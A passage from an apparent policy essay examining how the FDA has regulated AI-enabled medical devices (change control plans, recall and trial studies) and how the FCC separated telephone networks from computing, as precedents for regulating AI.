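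In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find it unclear why the FDA used enforcement discretion when it could have read the third criterion more broadly. They point out that enforcement discretion has the same result for developers but leaves the agency free to change its mind. They also consider it unusual that the FDA made such large changes without asking for public comment.

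On January 6 the FDA also relaxed its policy on wellness products. It had earlier warned the wearables company WHOOP that a blood pressure feature made its product a device even if WHOOP sold it for wellness, because measuring blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. Under the new policy, a non-invasive wearable can estimate blood pressure for wellness if the company makes no medical claims and meets several other conditions. The statute did not change between the warning and the new policy. A definition based on intended use can easily cover new products, but it gives the officials who interpret it a lot of discretion.

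### Reviewing the company

Software developers update their products far more often than hardware makers, and each significant change to a cleared device could require another submission. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot called the Software Precertification Program, or Pre-Cert, to see whether it could review the developer and spend less time on each product. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson.

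The FDA planned to assess how well a company developed, tested and monitored its software, looking at patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether staff looked for problems before they caused harm. A company that did well could bring lower-risk software to market with a shorter review or none, and in return would share data on how the software performed in use. The FDA was trying to adapt its tools, but it would also have needed new expertise to judge a company's engineering culture rather than a test report.

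Device law was an obstacle because it requires the FDA to classify and review devices and has no category for a trusted company. In 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned whether the agency had the authority to run such a scheme. To stay within existing law, the FDA tested the approach alongside ordinary De Novo reviews, which left it with few products to study. When it closed the pilot in September 2022, it concluded that the approach would need new legislation.

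Pre-Cert therefore ended without settling whether a good company reliably makes good software. AECL is a reason for doubt, since it was an established company but blamed a switch and claimed a huge improvement in safety. However, a proper review of its software practices might have exposed the problem.

### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan is a more modest solution. The FDA still reviews the product, but the company also submits a plan describing particular future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The agency proposed the idea in 2019 for software that uses machine learning. Congress wrote it into law for devices generally in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's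 *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

In its plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Congress also added a safeguard against long chains of predicates. When a later product uses a device with a plan as its predicate, the FDA compares the product with the version of the device it reviewed, not with one the company changed afterwards.

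In 2018 the FDA used the 510(k) route to clear BriefCase, a program that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head and alerts a radiologist to suspicious cases. In tests before clearance, a hypothetical program of this kind finds 90 of every 100 bleeds and raises a false alarm on 10 of every 100 normal scans. The program is "locked", so it gives the same result for the same scan until the company replaces it. A year later the company retrains it on thousands of new scans. The new version finds 94 of every 100 bleeds but raises a false alarm on 15 of every 100 normal scans, which could push other urgent patients down the queue.

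Without a plan, the company must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it thinks so, as it should here, it files a new 510(k), and hospitals keep using the old version while the FDA reviews the new one. If it decides the change is too small to matter, it records its reasons and releases the update, and the FDA may see those reasons only at an inspection. The company must make this decision each time it retrains the software, so it has a reason to save up improvements and release them together.

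Now suppose the FDA cleared the program with a plan that allows retraining on more adult head scans, including scans from one additional make of scanner. On test scans that the company has kept out of training, every new version must find at least 90 bleeds in 100 and raise no more than 12 false alarms. The version with 15 false alarms fails, so the company cannot release it under the plan. The company retrains the program again, and the new version finds 93 bleeds and raises 11 false alarms. The company then updates the labelling and releases this version without another FDA review.

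| Change | Without a plan | With this plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on more adult scans | New 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Release if the new version passes the tests |
| Accepting scans from the additional make of scanner | Probably a new 510(k) | Release if the new version passes the tests |
| Reading children's scans | New submission | New submission |
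| Looking for tumours as well as bleeding | New submission | New submission |

Under the plan, the FDA judges the tests that every version must pass instead of judging each version. Its reviewers need to know whether the test scans resemble those of patients in ordinary hospitals, and whether 12 false alarms is a sensible limit. If they get either wrong, every update can pass and the program can still perform badly. The law allows the FDA to require the company to report when the device stops working as intended under the plan, but the company can do so only if someone detects the problem.

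Thirty-five years passed between the first draft software policy and a statutory way of handling frequent updates. By then, the FDA had been authorising AI-enabled devices for 27 years. The FDA proposed the solution, which supports the view that existing regulators can adapt. But Congress had to write the plans into law, and they work only for changes that a company can describe beforehand. A program that writes free text can't be tested against a simple count of missed bleeds. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026. In August the agency asked for comments on a new approach to such devices, based on their competency (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

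## Does device review work on software that changes? The FDA's record

In September 2026 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier. According to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), 1,553 of them, or 96 percent, came through 510(k) clearance, the route for a product substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only 21 went through full premarket approval. The FDA authorised 18 of these devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters are for radiology, and none uses generative AI.

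These numbers show that an old review system can authorise a lot of new software. It is harder to tell whether the reviewers catch bad products, because outside researchers depend mostly on the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* and the summaries the agency publishes. According to the FDA, the list omits some authorised devices because the agency has not yet published their summaries. Companies may also have run tests that they never made public.

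### How often companies retrain their models

Companies can usually improve a model by training it on more scans, so researchers have looked at how often they do this after clearance. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) grouped 567 FDA authorisations, the latest from mid-2023, into 416 distinct devices. They counted a new authorisation as an update if its predicate was an AI device from the same manufacturer with the same product code, the FDA's label for what a device does. Companies had updated 101 of the 416 devices, but reported retraining the model on new data for only six.

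Most of the other updates gave companies something new to sell. Companies added a task to 55 devices. For example, one extended a program that found wrist fractures to ankles and elbows. Another 21 devices began to accept a new kind of input, such as 3D mammograms. The median gap between one authorisation and the next was 17 months. Companies gave little detail even about the six retrained devices. For a version of BriefCase that looks for broken ribs, the company reported only that it had used a larger data set.

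Six is a minimum, because the data leave out any retraining that a company considered too minor for a new submission, and for another 22 devices the company reported a change to the model without explaining it. The FDA requires a new submission only for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, though Wu and colleagues write that any change to a cleared model requires one. They also mention the cost of new data and computing, and suspect that new features earn more than retraining does. Their data cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of these financial incentives.

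They also ran an experiment to find out what patients lose when a model stays fixed. They trained each model to spot a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from one of three American hospitals, then tested it at the other two. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random X-ray without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

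The model trained at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland scored about 0.84 on that hospital's scans but 0.645 on scans from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Retraining it on 5,000 Boston scans raised its score there to 0.883 but lowered its score on the Maryland scans to 0.691. Across all six pairings of hospitals, retraining raised the score at the new hospital by an average of 0.075 and lowered it at the original one by an average of 0.176.

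These were research models, and a company could probably avoid much of the loss by retraining on old and new scans together. The result is still awkward for a regulator that clears one version of a product for the whole country, because the version that worked best in Boston was much worse in Maryland.

Change control plans, in which the FDA approves a company's future updates in advance, came too late to affect these figures. Of the 168 AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024, 28 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has already been updated under one. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for finding sick patients and ruling out healthy ones, on patients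 whose data had not been used in the retraining. The company also had to check that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. Congress meant the plans to work this way, but Fibresolve is only one example.

### Recalls

In a recall, a company corrects a product or takes it off the market, usually voluntarily. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices, or 6.3 percent. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of those events.

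About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues think the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI. They may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the FDA had authorised most of these devices since 2020, leaving little time for late recalls.

They also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The odds were 5.9 times higher if the manufacturer was publicly traded. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors press such companies to launch quickly. Public companies may also have more machines in use, and so more chances to discover a fault.

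*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them.

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
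| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

On these raw figures, companies recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one. Ren and colleagues then built a statistical model that accounted for many features. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports against it, they estimated a 3.7 percent chance of recall in the first year with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap almost completely.

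Ren and colleagues' main finding is that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a higher risk of recall. They estimate a 39 percent increase, but the plausible range runs from a 16 percent decrease to a more than threefold increase, so the data are compatible with no effect. The clearest association was with hardware, which raised the risk more than fourfold. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so hardware may explain some of their result. But Ren and colleagues had only 43 recalls, and their method shrinks weak associations, so they could have missed a real effect.

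Recalls are an ambiguous measure of safety. A company that monitors its product closely will find more faults, while the maker of a program that misses tumours may never learn of the errors.

### Trials and patient outcomes

Studies of the evidence gathered before clearance find large gaps. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public documents for 903 devices. Of the 505 with a reported clinical study, 193 had been tested on existing records, 41 in a prospective study without random assignment, and 12 in a randomised trial. The documents did not specify the design for the other 259. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

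Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a stricter standard. They searched for registered trials of every device on the FDA's list in December 2025 and found trials of 34. Twelve devices had results in peer-reviewed journals. Only three had trials whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

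That paper's title is stronger than its method supports. The researchers found trials mainly through registry links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that a company had not registered or linked. They had no comparison group of ordinary devices, and they acknowledge that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight. Patient outcomes are also a demanding standard for many of these products. A program that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue might save lives, but a trial would need a great many patients to detect the effect.

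A 2022 review that Kim cites gives more direct evidence that accuracy falls in new settings. It covered 86 radiology algorithms that researchers had tested on data from outside the original source, and 70 of them did worse on that data. About half of the algorithms lost five percentage points or less, but a few lost more than 20. Kim does not say how many of the 86 the FDA had cleared, so the review is a good reason to require outside testing but does not measure how cleared products perform.

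### Why equivalence is a poor test of a learned model

Kim blames the design of device review itself. Judging a product by its purpose and by comparison with an older one made sense for catheters and leg braces, because an engineer can largely predict what a physical device will do from its shape and materials. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from training, so its design is a poor guide to what it will do.

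Kim cites an experiment in which researchers trained four identical neural networks from different random starting points. The networks learned some of the same features, but other features in one network had no counterpart in the others. In another, researchers repeatedly reset only the final layer of a language model and retrained it, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Kim concludes that similar technology is not evidence of similar performance in learned models, even though it helps a product qualify as equivalent.

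Device law also allows some differences in technology, so the FDA has cleared AI products as equivalents of ordinary software. In 2020, for example, it cleared WRDensity, which uses AI to assess breast density in scans. WRDensity's chain of predicates includes products without AI and goes back to at least 1991, where the FDA's records for it end.

Kim similarly complains that the FDA puts very different devices in the same risk class. Class II, the moderate-risk class, includes SnoreSounds, which analyses snoring, and a Brainomix program that assesses strokes in their first six hours. It also includes both image programs that only adjust brightness and ones that use deep learning to outline organs. Only 16 of the 1,247 AI devices he counted (1.3 percent) were in class III, the highest-risk class, compared with 22 percent of all the devices that the FDA reviewed from 2016 to 2024.

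His most striking example is less reliable. The FDA's database lists the clearance for the Therac-25, the radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses, under powered treatment couches, whereas he writes that the machine shares a category with a clamp that holds a patient's head still. "Couch" describes the machine little better, so the example still shows how crude the categories can be. The small number of AI devices in class III is weaker evidence, because that class is for the riskiest products and most AI devices read images for a doctor.

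Kim also goes too far when he describes 510(k) as a route with no testing requirements. The law lets the FDA ask for data when it needs them to judge equivalence, and more than half of the devices that Windecker and colleagues examined had a reported clinical study. Kim argues more convincingly that the FDA has set no fixed standard for these studies, so their size and quality vary widely.

He adds that a learned model can often do more than its maker claims for it, a problem that conventional devices rarely have. Brainomix also sells a program that alerts a doctor to scans that may show a stroke. The FDA cleared it only for sorting the queue of scans, but the model must recognise signs of stroke to do that. Doctors who find the alerts reliable might start treating them as a diagnosis, although nobody has tested that use. A doctor can work out from a catheter's diameter and flow rate whether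 an unapproved use is safe, but for a learned model, as for a drug, somebody has to run a test.

### Kim's three remedies

Kim's most modest proposal would stay within device law. An AI product could claim a predicate only if it performed at least as well as that predicate on recent data that its makers had not used in training. The test would not have to be a full clinical trial. Congress would also let the FDA refuse clearance because of uses beyond the one the company proposed, such as using a stroke alert for diagnosis. The test on fresh data seems well worth requiring, because it would compare results instead of designs. The power to consider other uses would be harder to apply, since almost any capable model has some use that nobody has tested.

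Kim also considers regulating medical AI as a drug. Doctors have long used drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and the FDA handles them by requiring trials. Trials of AI could be cheaper, because companies could often test many models on the same stored scans. But Kim admits that the FDA's drug centre would have to build expertise in AI and that nearly every product would combine a drug with a device. Each new version might also need its own application. Companies that rarely retrain their models under 510(k) would probably do so even less often under drug review.

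In the long run, Kim prefers a new centre inside the FDA. He points to RayStation, which can read a patient's scans, plan proton therapy and carry out the plan once a clinician approves it. He thinks such systems blur the line between a product and a practitioner, and that specialists would handle them better. The FDA lost many staff in 2025, so it may struggle to open another centre. Kim objects to the FDA's device rules, but his proposal would keep medical AI within the agency, and he does not argue that a general AI agency should take over.

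### The case for clearing early and monitoring afterwards

The FDA's answer is to spread its oversight across the life of a product, requiring less evidence before sale and more monitoring afterwards. According to Kim, the agency now also counts it as a safety problem when patients cannot get a treatment that might save their lives. This is reasonable, because if a hospital has no program to flag bleeding on brain scans, some patients will wait too long for treatment, and nobody will report the missing software as the cause.

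Supporters of 510(k) can also point to Lee and colleagues' estimate that about 92 percent of AI devices remain free of recalls five years after clearance. Long trials are a particular problem for software because, as Abulibdeh and colleagues concede, the version tested may be obsolete by the end. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without change control plans, repeated FDA reviews could keep useful improvements from patients. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the FDA maintains that the products on its list have had "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", which included whether the study populations were diverse enough.

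Kim notes that all current medical AI models are locked, so they change only when the company releases a new version. Some of the enthusiasm for monitoring comes from misunderstanding this. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, for example, argues that one-time validation cannot work because AI models evolve as they are exposed to new data. The main reason to monitor a locked model is that its surroundings change. Hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients, so accuracy can fall even if the software stays the same.

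Life-cycle oversight therefore needs a reliable way to notice falling accuracy, and the FDA does not have one yet. In 2025 it issued draft guidance that covers plans to detect such drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. The agency's main database of adverse events has long contained incomplete and inaccurate reports, and the FDA warns against using it to calculate how often devices fail. Congress's investigators reported in 2024 that the FDA had begun to build a more active system, but the agency told them it had far less funding than it needed.

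Ren and colleagues' data show that the present system picks up little. They searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries and found nothing for 826 of the 903 devices. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in either source. Some matches probably failed because product names differed, but a regulator relying on these reports would still have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

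### How well the old tool has adapted

The FDA's experience gives some support for having existing regulators handle AI. The agency has reviewed more than 1,600 products under a law written for physical devices, most of them have never been recalled, and it now has a legal way to approve updates in advance. None of these studies counted injured patients, so they cannot show whether the reviews kept people safe. They show that the FDA often cleared products without public evidence that they would work in a new hospital, and that companies rarely reported retraining them.

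The FDA could fix part of this without a new statute. For Class II devices, it can set special controls, which are extra requirements for a whole category of product, and it has already written detailed ones relevant to AI for at least one category. But according to Kim, the five largest categories, which hold nearly half of all AI devices, have no controls specific to AI. Requiring companies in those categories to test on data from outside hospitals would address much of his criticism. The FDA has been slow to use a power it already has, which is a reason to doubt that dozens of regulators will adapt on their own.

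All this experience is with programs that do one job, such as finding a fracture or a bleed. Reviewers can compare such a program with an older product or a set of known diagnoses. The FDA (2026) is still asking the public how it should review and monitor devices built on generative AI. Kim's worry about untested uses applies much more strongly to these devices, because a model that can discuss any illness has far more untested uses than a stroke alert.

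## Can a regulator govern one layer and leave the rest alone? The FCC and computing, 1966 to 1996

The FDA regulates medical apps but not the phones they run on. The FCC did the opposite with computing. It regulated the telephone network, which everybody shared, and mostly left alone what people did with the computers connected to it. The agency needed three long proceedings, known as the Computer Inquiries, to decide where the network ended and computing began, and how to enforce that boundary.

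### Stock prices over a telephone line

In the 1960s computers were so expensive that many businesses rented time on somebody else's computer and connected to it over a telephone line. Telephone companies were common carriers under the Communications Act of 1934, so they had to serve all customers on reasonable terms. They published those terms in documents called tariffs, which the FCC could reject. Nobody regulated computer companies this way.

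Bunker-Ramo, which supplied stockbrokers with prices on electronic displays, planned a service called Telequote IV that would also let a brokerage's branch offices send orders and messages to one another through a central computer. According to History of Computer Communications' *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone*, AT&T and the telegraph company Western Union refused to lease it lines for the service. They argued that passing messages between offices was a carrier's business, that their tariffs did not let customers do it, and that doing it would make Bunker-Ramo a regulated carrier. In February 1966 Bunker-Ramo settled for a modified service.

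The carriers had a point. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) compares early computer messages to telegrams, which operators also stored and forwarded from office to office. The FCC regulated telegrams but not computer messages, which were cheaper. The carriers also had a conflict of interest, since the new service threatened their business and could not run without their lines.

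Bernard Strassburg, head of the FCC bureau responsible for carriers, had already set up a small group to study such problems. He wanted a regulator to be "out in front" for once, so the agency opened a public inquiry in November 1966. More than sixty organisations sent over 3,000 pages of replies, as Dunn recorded in *Policy Issues Presented by the Interdependence of Computer and Communications Services*.

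### Sorting computers by their main job

The first inquiry ended in March 1971 with a vote of four to three. The FCC tried to separate the computers that ran the communications network from the computers connected to it that people used to process data. It would regulate communications but not data processing, because the data processing market already had many competitors and was easy to enter.

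The FCC's treatment of a mixed service like Bunker-Ramo's depended on the service's main purpose. The FCC would regulate none of the service if the messages were incidental to the data processing, and all of it if the data processing was incidental to the messages. A service's legal status could therefore change without its technology changing, if brokers who had mostly looked up prices began mostly sending messages.

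The rule would also have required the ARPANET to operate as a common carrier if anyone had sold it commercially to the general public, according to History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1970-1971*. The ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network and a direct ancestor of the internet, went online in 1969.

The FCC let telephone companies sell data processing too, but the larger ones had to do so through a subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment. The subsidiary leased lines under the same public tariffs as its competitors. Without this separation, a telephone company could have given those competitors worse lines, or undercut their prices by charging part of its computing costs to telephone customers, who had no other provider. The rule barely affected AT&T, because a 1956 antitrust settlement already confined it to communications.

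### Basic and enhanced services

The microprocessor soon made these categories obsolete. A terminal on an office desk could now both process data and handle communications, and telephone companies were building computers into their networks. The FCC opened a second inquiry in 1976. Its first draft proposed three categories (basic voice, basic non-voice and enhanced non-voice). The agency later admitted that commenters had "uniformly criticized" its definitions.

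The final decision, in 1980, sorted services, rather than machines, into only two categories. A basic service moves a customer's information from one place to another without changing it. An enhanced service does anything more, such as processing the content or format of what the customer sends, supplying new information, or letting the customer use stored information. For example, a telephone call to a voicemail system is a basic service, and the voicemail is an enhanced one. Almost any enhancement put a service in the second category, so nobody had to work out its main purpose.

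| Service | Rules of 1971 | Rules of 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone call | Regulated | Basic, regulated |
| Stock prices from a central computer | Unregulated | Enhanced, unregulated |
| Stock prices plus messages between branches | Depends on the main purpose | Enhanced, unregulated |
| Computer messages sold on their own | Regulated | Enhanced, unregulated |

Along with this freedom, the FCC imposed duties on the telephone companies. Any carrier that owned lines and sold enhanced services had to offer competitors the underlying basic service on the same terms it gave its own operation. AT&T also had to keep its enhanced services in a separate subsidiary. The agency stopped regulating telephones, modems and other equipment on customers' premises, so carriers could no longer sell them as part of regulated service.

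### From separate companies to equal treatment

AT&T disliked having to keep its computer business in a separate subsidiary. The economists Baumol and Willig, who consulted for the company, argued in the 1980s that the telephone network had itself become a giant computer. If they were right, the rule was wasting the benefits of combining the telephone and computer businesses.

After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, regional Bell companies owned most local lines. In its third inquiry, in 1986, the FCC decided that requiring them to use separate subsidiaries was unnecessarily cumbersome. It kept the basic and enhanced categories but let a Bell company sell both from one business if it treated competitors equally. Cannon's *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete*, a guide to the rules, lists what the company had to promise. If it sold voicemail, it had to explain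 how a rival voicemail firm would get the same technical interfaces, line quality and speed of repair, and it had to charge its own voicemail operation the full published price for lines. In a further stage, the Bell companies had to divide their networks into elements that competitors could order individually.

Outsiders can check whether a company has set up a subsidiary much more easily than they can check whether its engineers repair a rival's lines as quickly as its own, so the FCC relied on audits and regular reports. A federal appeals court ruled against parts of the scheme in 1990 and again in 1994, when it found that the agency had not adequately explained why it no longer required a more fundamental division of the networks. The FCC let the companies continue under interim terms, and in 2001 it still had not finished its response to the court.

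The agency therefore changed its categories once in thirty years, in 1980, but changed its enforcement methods more often. In 1986 it said it had dealt with these issues "on a virtually continuous basis" for two decades.

### Access charges and cheap dial-up

The basic and enhanced categories also affected what people paid to go online. A long-distance telephone company had to pay the local companies at both ends for every minute of a call. In 1983 the FCC considered whether providers of enhanced services should pay these access charges too, since they also used local lines to carry information across state borders. It decided to treat them as ordinary business customers because they were not common carriers and did not use the local network in the same way as long-distance companies.

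An internet service provider could therefore rent ordinary business lines at a flat monthly price with unlimited incoming calls. Its customers dialled a local number, which in most places cost them nothing extra. If the provider had paid an access charge of one cent a minute, a customer who spent an hour online every day would have cost it $18 a month in charges. In 1999 a typical subscription cost about $20, so the provider would have had to nearly double its price or start charging by the minute.

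Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, credits the exemption with helping more than 6,000 American providers to offer cheap dial-up access. He contrasts this with Britain, where customers paid by the minute for local calls. American providers earned over $15 billion in 1998, against $4 billion for all of Europe.

The comparison supports Oxman's view that charging by the minute discouraged use, but it does not isolate the effect of the exemption. British callers paid for the local call itself, and flat-rate local calling in the United States depended on state regulators as well as the FCC. He also blames weak competition for Britain's expensive leased lines, which raised providers' costs.

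The exemption, too, was partly an intervention by the FCC, because it set the terms on which telephone companies served a young industry. The agency acknowledged that providers used the kind of access for which long-distance companies paid, but it kept the exemption partly to avoid disrupting that industry.

### The distinction becomes law

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress adopted a similar distinction under new names. The act imposed common-carrier duties on telecommunications services, which offer transmission to the public for a fee, but not on information services, which offer the ability to create, store, process or retrieve information by means of telecommunications. Congress took the definition of an information service almost word for word from the court settlement that broke up AT&T.

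In 1998 the FCC told Congress that the new categories appeared to match its old ones, and that internet providers sold information services. The main difference was that the FCC could no longer replace the categories by itself, as it had done in 1980. It could still decide which services belonged in each, and after 2002 the fight over broadband centred on that power.

Some services were already hard to classify. In April 1999 the telephone company U S West asked the FCC to rule that companies carrying ordinary phone calls over the internet should pay access charges. It argued that the service was telecommunications, even though it used internet technology, because someone calling from one telephone to another might not notice any difference from a normal call.

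### Did the internet grow because the FCC held back?

The Computer Inquiries matter in the debate over AI because Thierer and Jamison cite telephone regulation as a warning against an AI commission, while Hundt cites it in favour of one. Historians of the FCC similarly disagree about why the internet grew.

Oxman was a lawyer in the FCC's policy office, though his paper did not represent the agency's views. He argues that the FCC's most important contribution was to leave data services unregulated, and calls the effect of that decision "nothing short of explosive". His first lesson for regulators is not to apply old rules automatically to new technologies.

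Cannon, who worked in the same office, thinks this account omits half the policy. The FCC imposed safeguards on telephone companies to benefit computer networks, and he considers the Computer Inquiries necessary for the internet's success. Werbach, in *The Federal Computer Commission*, likewise rejects the conventional view that computing thrives because government leaves it alone. The Consumer Federation of America's *Pragmatic, Progressive* (2020) credits the rules that stopped AT&T from discriminating against data traffic.

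*The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"* (Blevins 2016) argues that both sides give the Computer Inquiries too much credit. Blevins found that companies commenting on the first inquiry complained less about outright blocking than about expensive, unsuitable service. AT&T charged for at least three minutes even if a computer needed the line for only a few seconds. A business that found a line carrying 2,000 bits per second too slow had to lease one carrying 50,000. Carriers also stopped customers from sharing lines and connecting their own equipment.

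The FCC dealt with most of these complaints in other proceedings. In 1969 it let a new company, MCI, sell private lines between St. Louis and Chicago in competition with AT&T, six years after MCI applied. In 1971 it opened that market to other new carriers. The first inquiry still helped. MCI used the comments as evidence that AT&T was failing computer users, and the FCC cited them when it admitted the other carriers. AT&T also cut its minimum charge to one minute during the inquiry.

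### Nine years to plug in a modem

The fight over equipment shows that even a simple principle could need a lot of enforcement. Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, sold the Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio so that someone on an oil rig could talk to the office. AT&T's tariff forbade customers to attach equipment that the company had not supplied. In June 1968 the FCC struck down the rule and said that carriers could restrict only harmful devices.

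AT&T then let customers connect other companies' modems, which computers needed to communicate over telephone lines, but only through a protective unit that AT&T installed and rented out for $2 to $4 a month. The first version of the unit prevented automatic dialling and unattended answering. AT&T's own modems could do both and did not need the unit.

In 1970 the National Academy of Sciences advised the FCC that technical standards and certification could protect the network. The agency adopted a certification programme in 1975, but AT&T and state regulators resisted it. According to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*, state regulators examined 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded that the equipment had harmed telephone service. The FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers'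 equipment and the telephone companies' own. A federal appeals court upheld the programme in March 1977, almost nine years after the Carterfone decision.

### How well each explanation fits

Oxman is right that the FCC could have regulated data processing and chose not to. But the 1971 rules would have regulated computer messages sold on their own, so the restraint was less complete than he suggests. His evidence also includes a good deal of regulation. He writes that the internet probably could not have developed without the equipment rules, which forced telephone companies to accept modems they had tried to exclude.

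Cannon's explanation fits this evidence better, but Blevins's dates are a problem for it. The duty to sell basic service separately came only in 1980, when computer networks had been growing for more than a decade. Blevins even argues that the second inquiry was mainly meant to help AT&T enter new markets. His objection is weaker for the 1990s, when thousands of dial-up providers had to buy local lines from their competitors. These providers relied on the access charge exemption, the right to connect modems and, in many places, the duties from the second and third inquiries.

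None of these accounts can show what would have happened without the FCC's rules. The Defense Department and later the National Science Foundation also funded the research network until 1995, and computers became much cheaper. At most, the record shows that freedom for computing companies was useful only when telephone companies had to sell them suitable lines. That requirement took continual enforcement, some of which failed in court.

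The case for such duties also depends on how much competition there is. Free State Foundation (2009), replying to Cannon, argued that broadband providers no longer had the market power that had worried the FCC during the Computer Inquiries. If so, the old duties had lost much of their purpose, even if they had worked well against AT&T. Blevins, by contrast, supports common-carrier duties for broadband. Like Cannon, he would regulate the physical network because it is the less competitive layer, so he and the foundation disagree partly about how many companies a customer can choose between.

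## Do old categories hold when challenged? Internet access, the courts and the ITU

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 put common-carrier duties on telecommunications services but not on information services. These categories suited dial-up, because one company carried the call and another provided the internet access. Then cable and telephone companies began selling fast internet access over their own lines, and one company did both jobs. Congress had not said which category the combined service belonged to.

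The classification of broadband mattered most for net neutrality, the principle that a provider should not block, slow or charge extra for particular websites. The FCC could easily impose this principle on a common carrier but found it very hard to impose on anyone else. It made four main decisions on how to classify broadband, and the outcome depended on which party held the majority.

| Year | FCC's category | Commission majority | Result in court |
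| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | Information service | Republican | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005, 6 to 3 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Democratic | Appeals court upheld it in 2016, 2 to 1 |
| 2017 | Information service | Republican | Appeals court upheld the classification in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Democratic | Appeals court struck it down in 2025 |

### One product or two

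The 2002 ruling covered cable broadband. The FCC reasoned that subscribers bought a package of email, newsgroups, space for a web page and the domain name system (DNS), which turns a web address into the numerical address of a computer. The cable company used transmission to deliver this package but, in the FCC's view, did not offer transmission as a separate service. Brand X, a small internet provider in Santa Monica that wanted to sell access over cable lines, therefore had no right to use them.

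Brand X was among those who challenged the ruling. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, followed its own precedent from another case, which held that cable broadband included a telecommunications service. The Supreme Court reversed it in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion focused on the word "offering". He wrote that people would normally say a car dealer offers cars, not engines and chassis. He thought the Act allowed either view, and under *Chevron* the Court had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that denies offering delivery but brings every pizza to the customer's house.

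The Court also held that an agency could depart from a court's earlier reading of a statute unless that court had found the statute unambiguous, and that an agency's change of mind was not a reason to refuse it deference. A later commission could therefore put broadband in the other category and expect judges to accept that too.

Later in 2005 the FCC gave the telephone companies' broadband service the same classification as cable broadband. This ended the companies' duty under the Computer Inquiries to sell the underlying transmission to rival internet providers.

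### Two attempts without common-carrier powers

The FCC still wanted to stop providers from interfering with traffic. In 2007 customers found that Comcast was disrupting BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files, and the next year the FCC ordered the company to disclose its practices and show that it had stopped. The agency relied on its "ancillary" authority, which lets it regulate matters closely connected with duties that Congress has given it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the order in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010). The FCC had relied heavily on congressional statements of policy about the internet, and the court held that such statements do not create duties.

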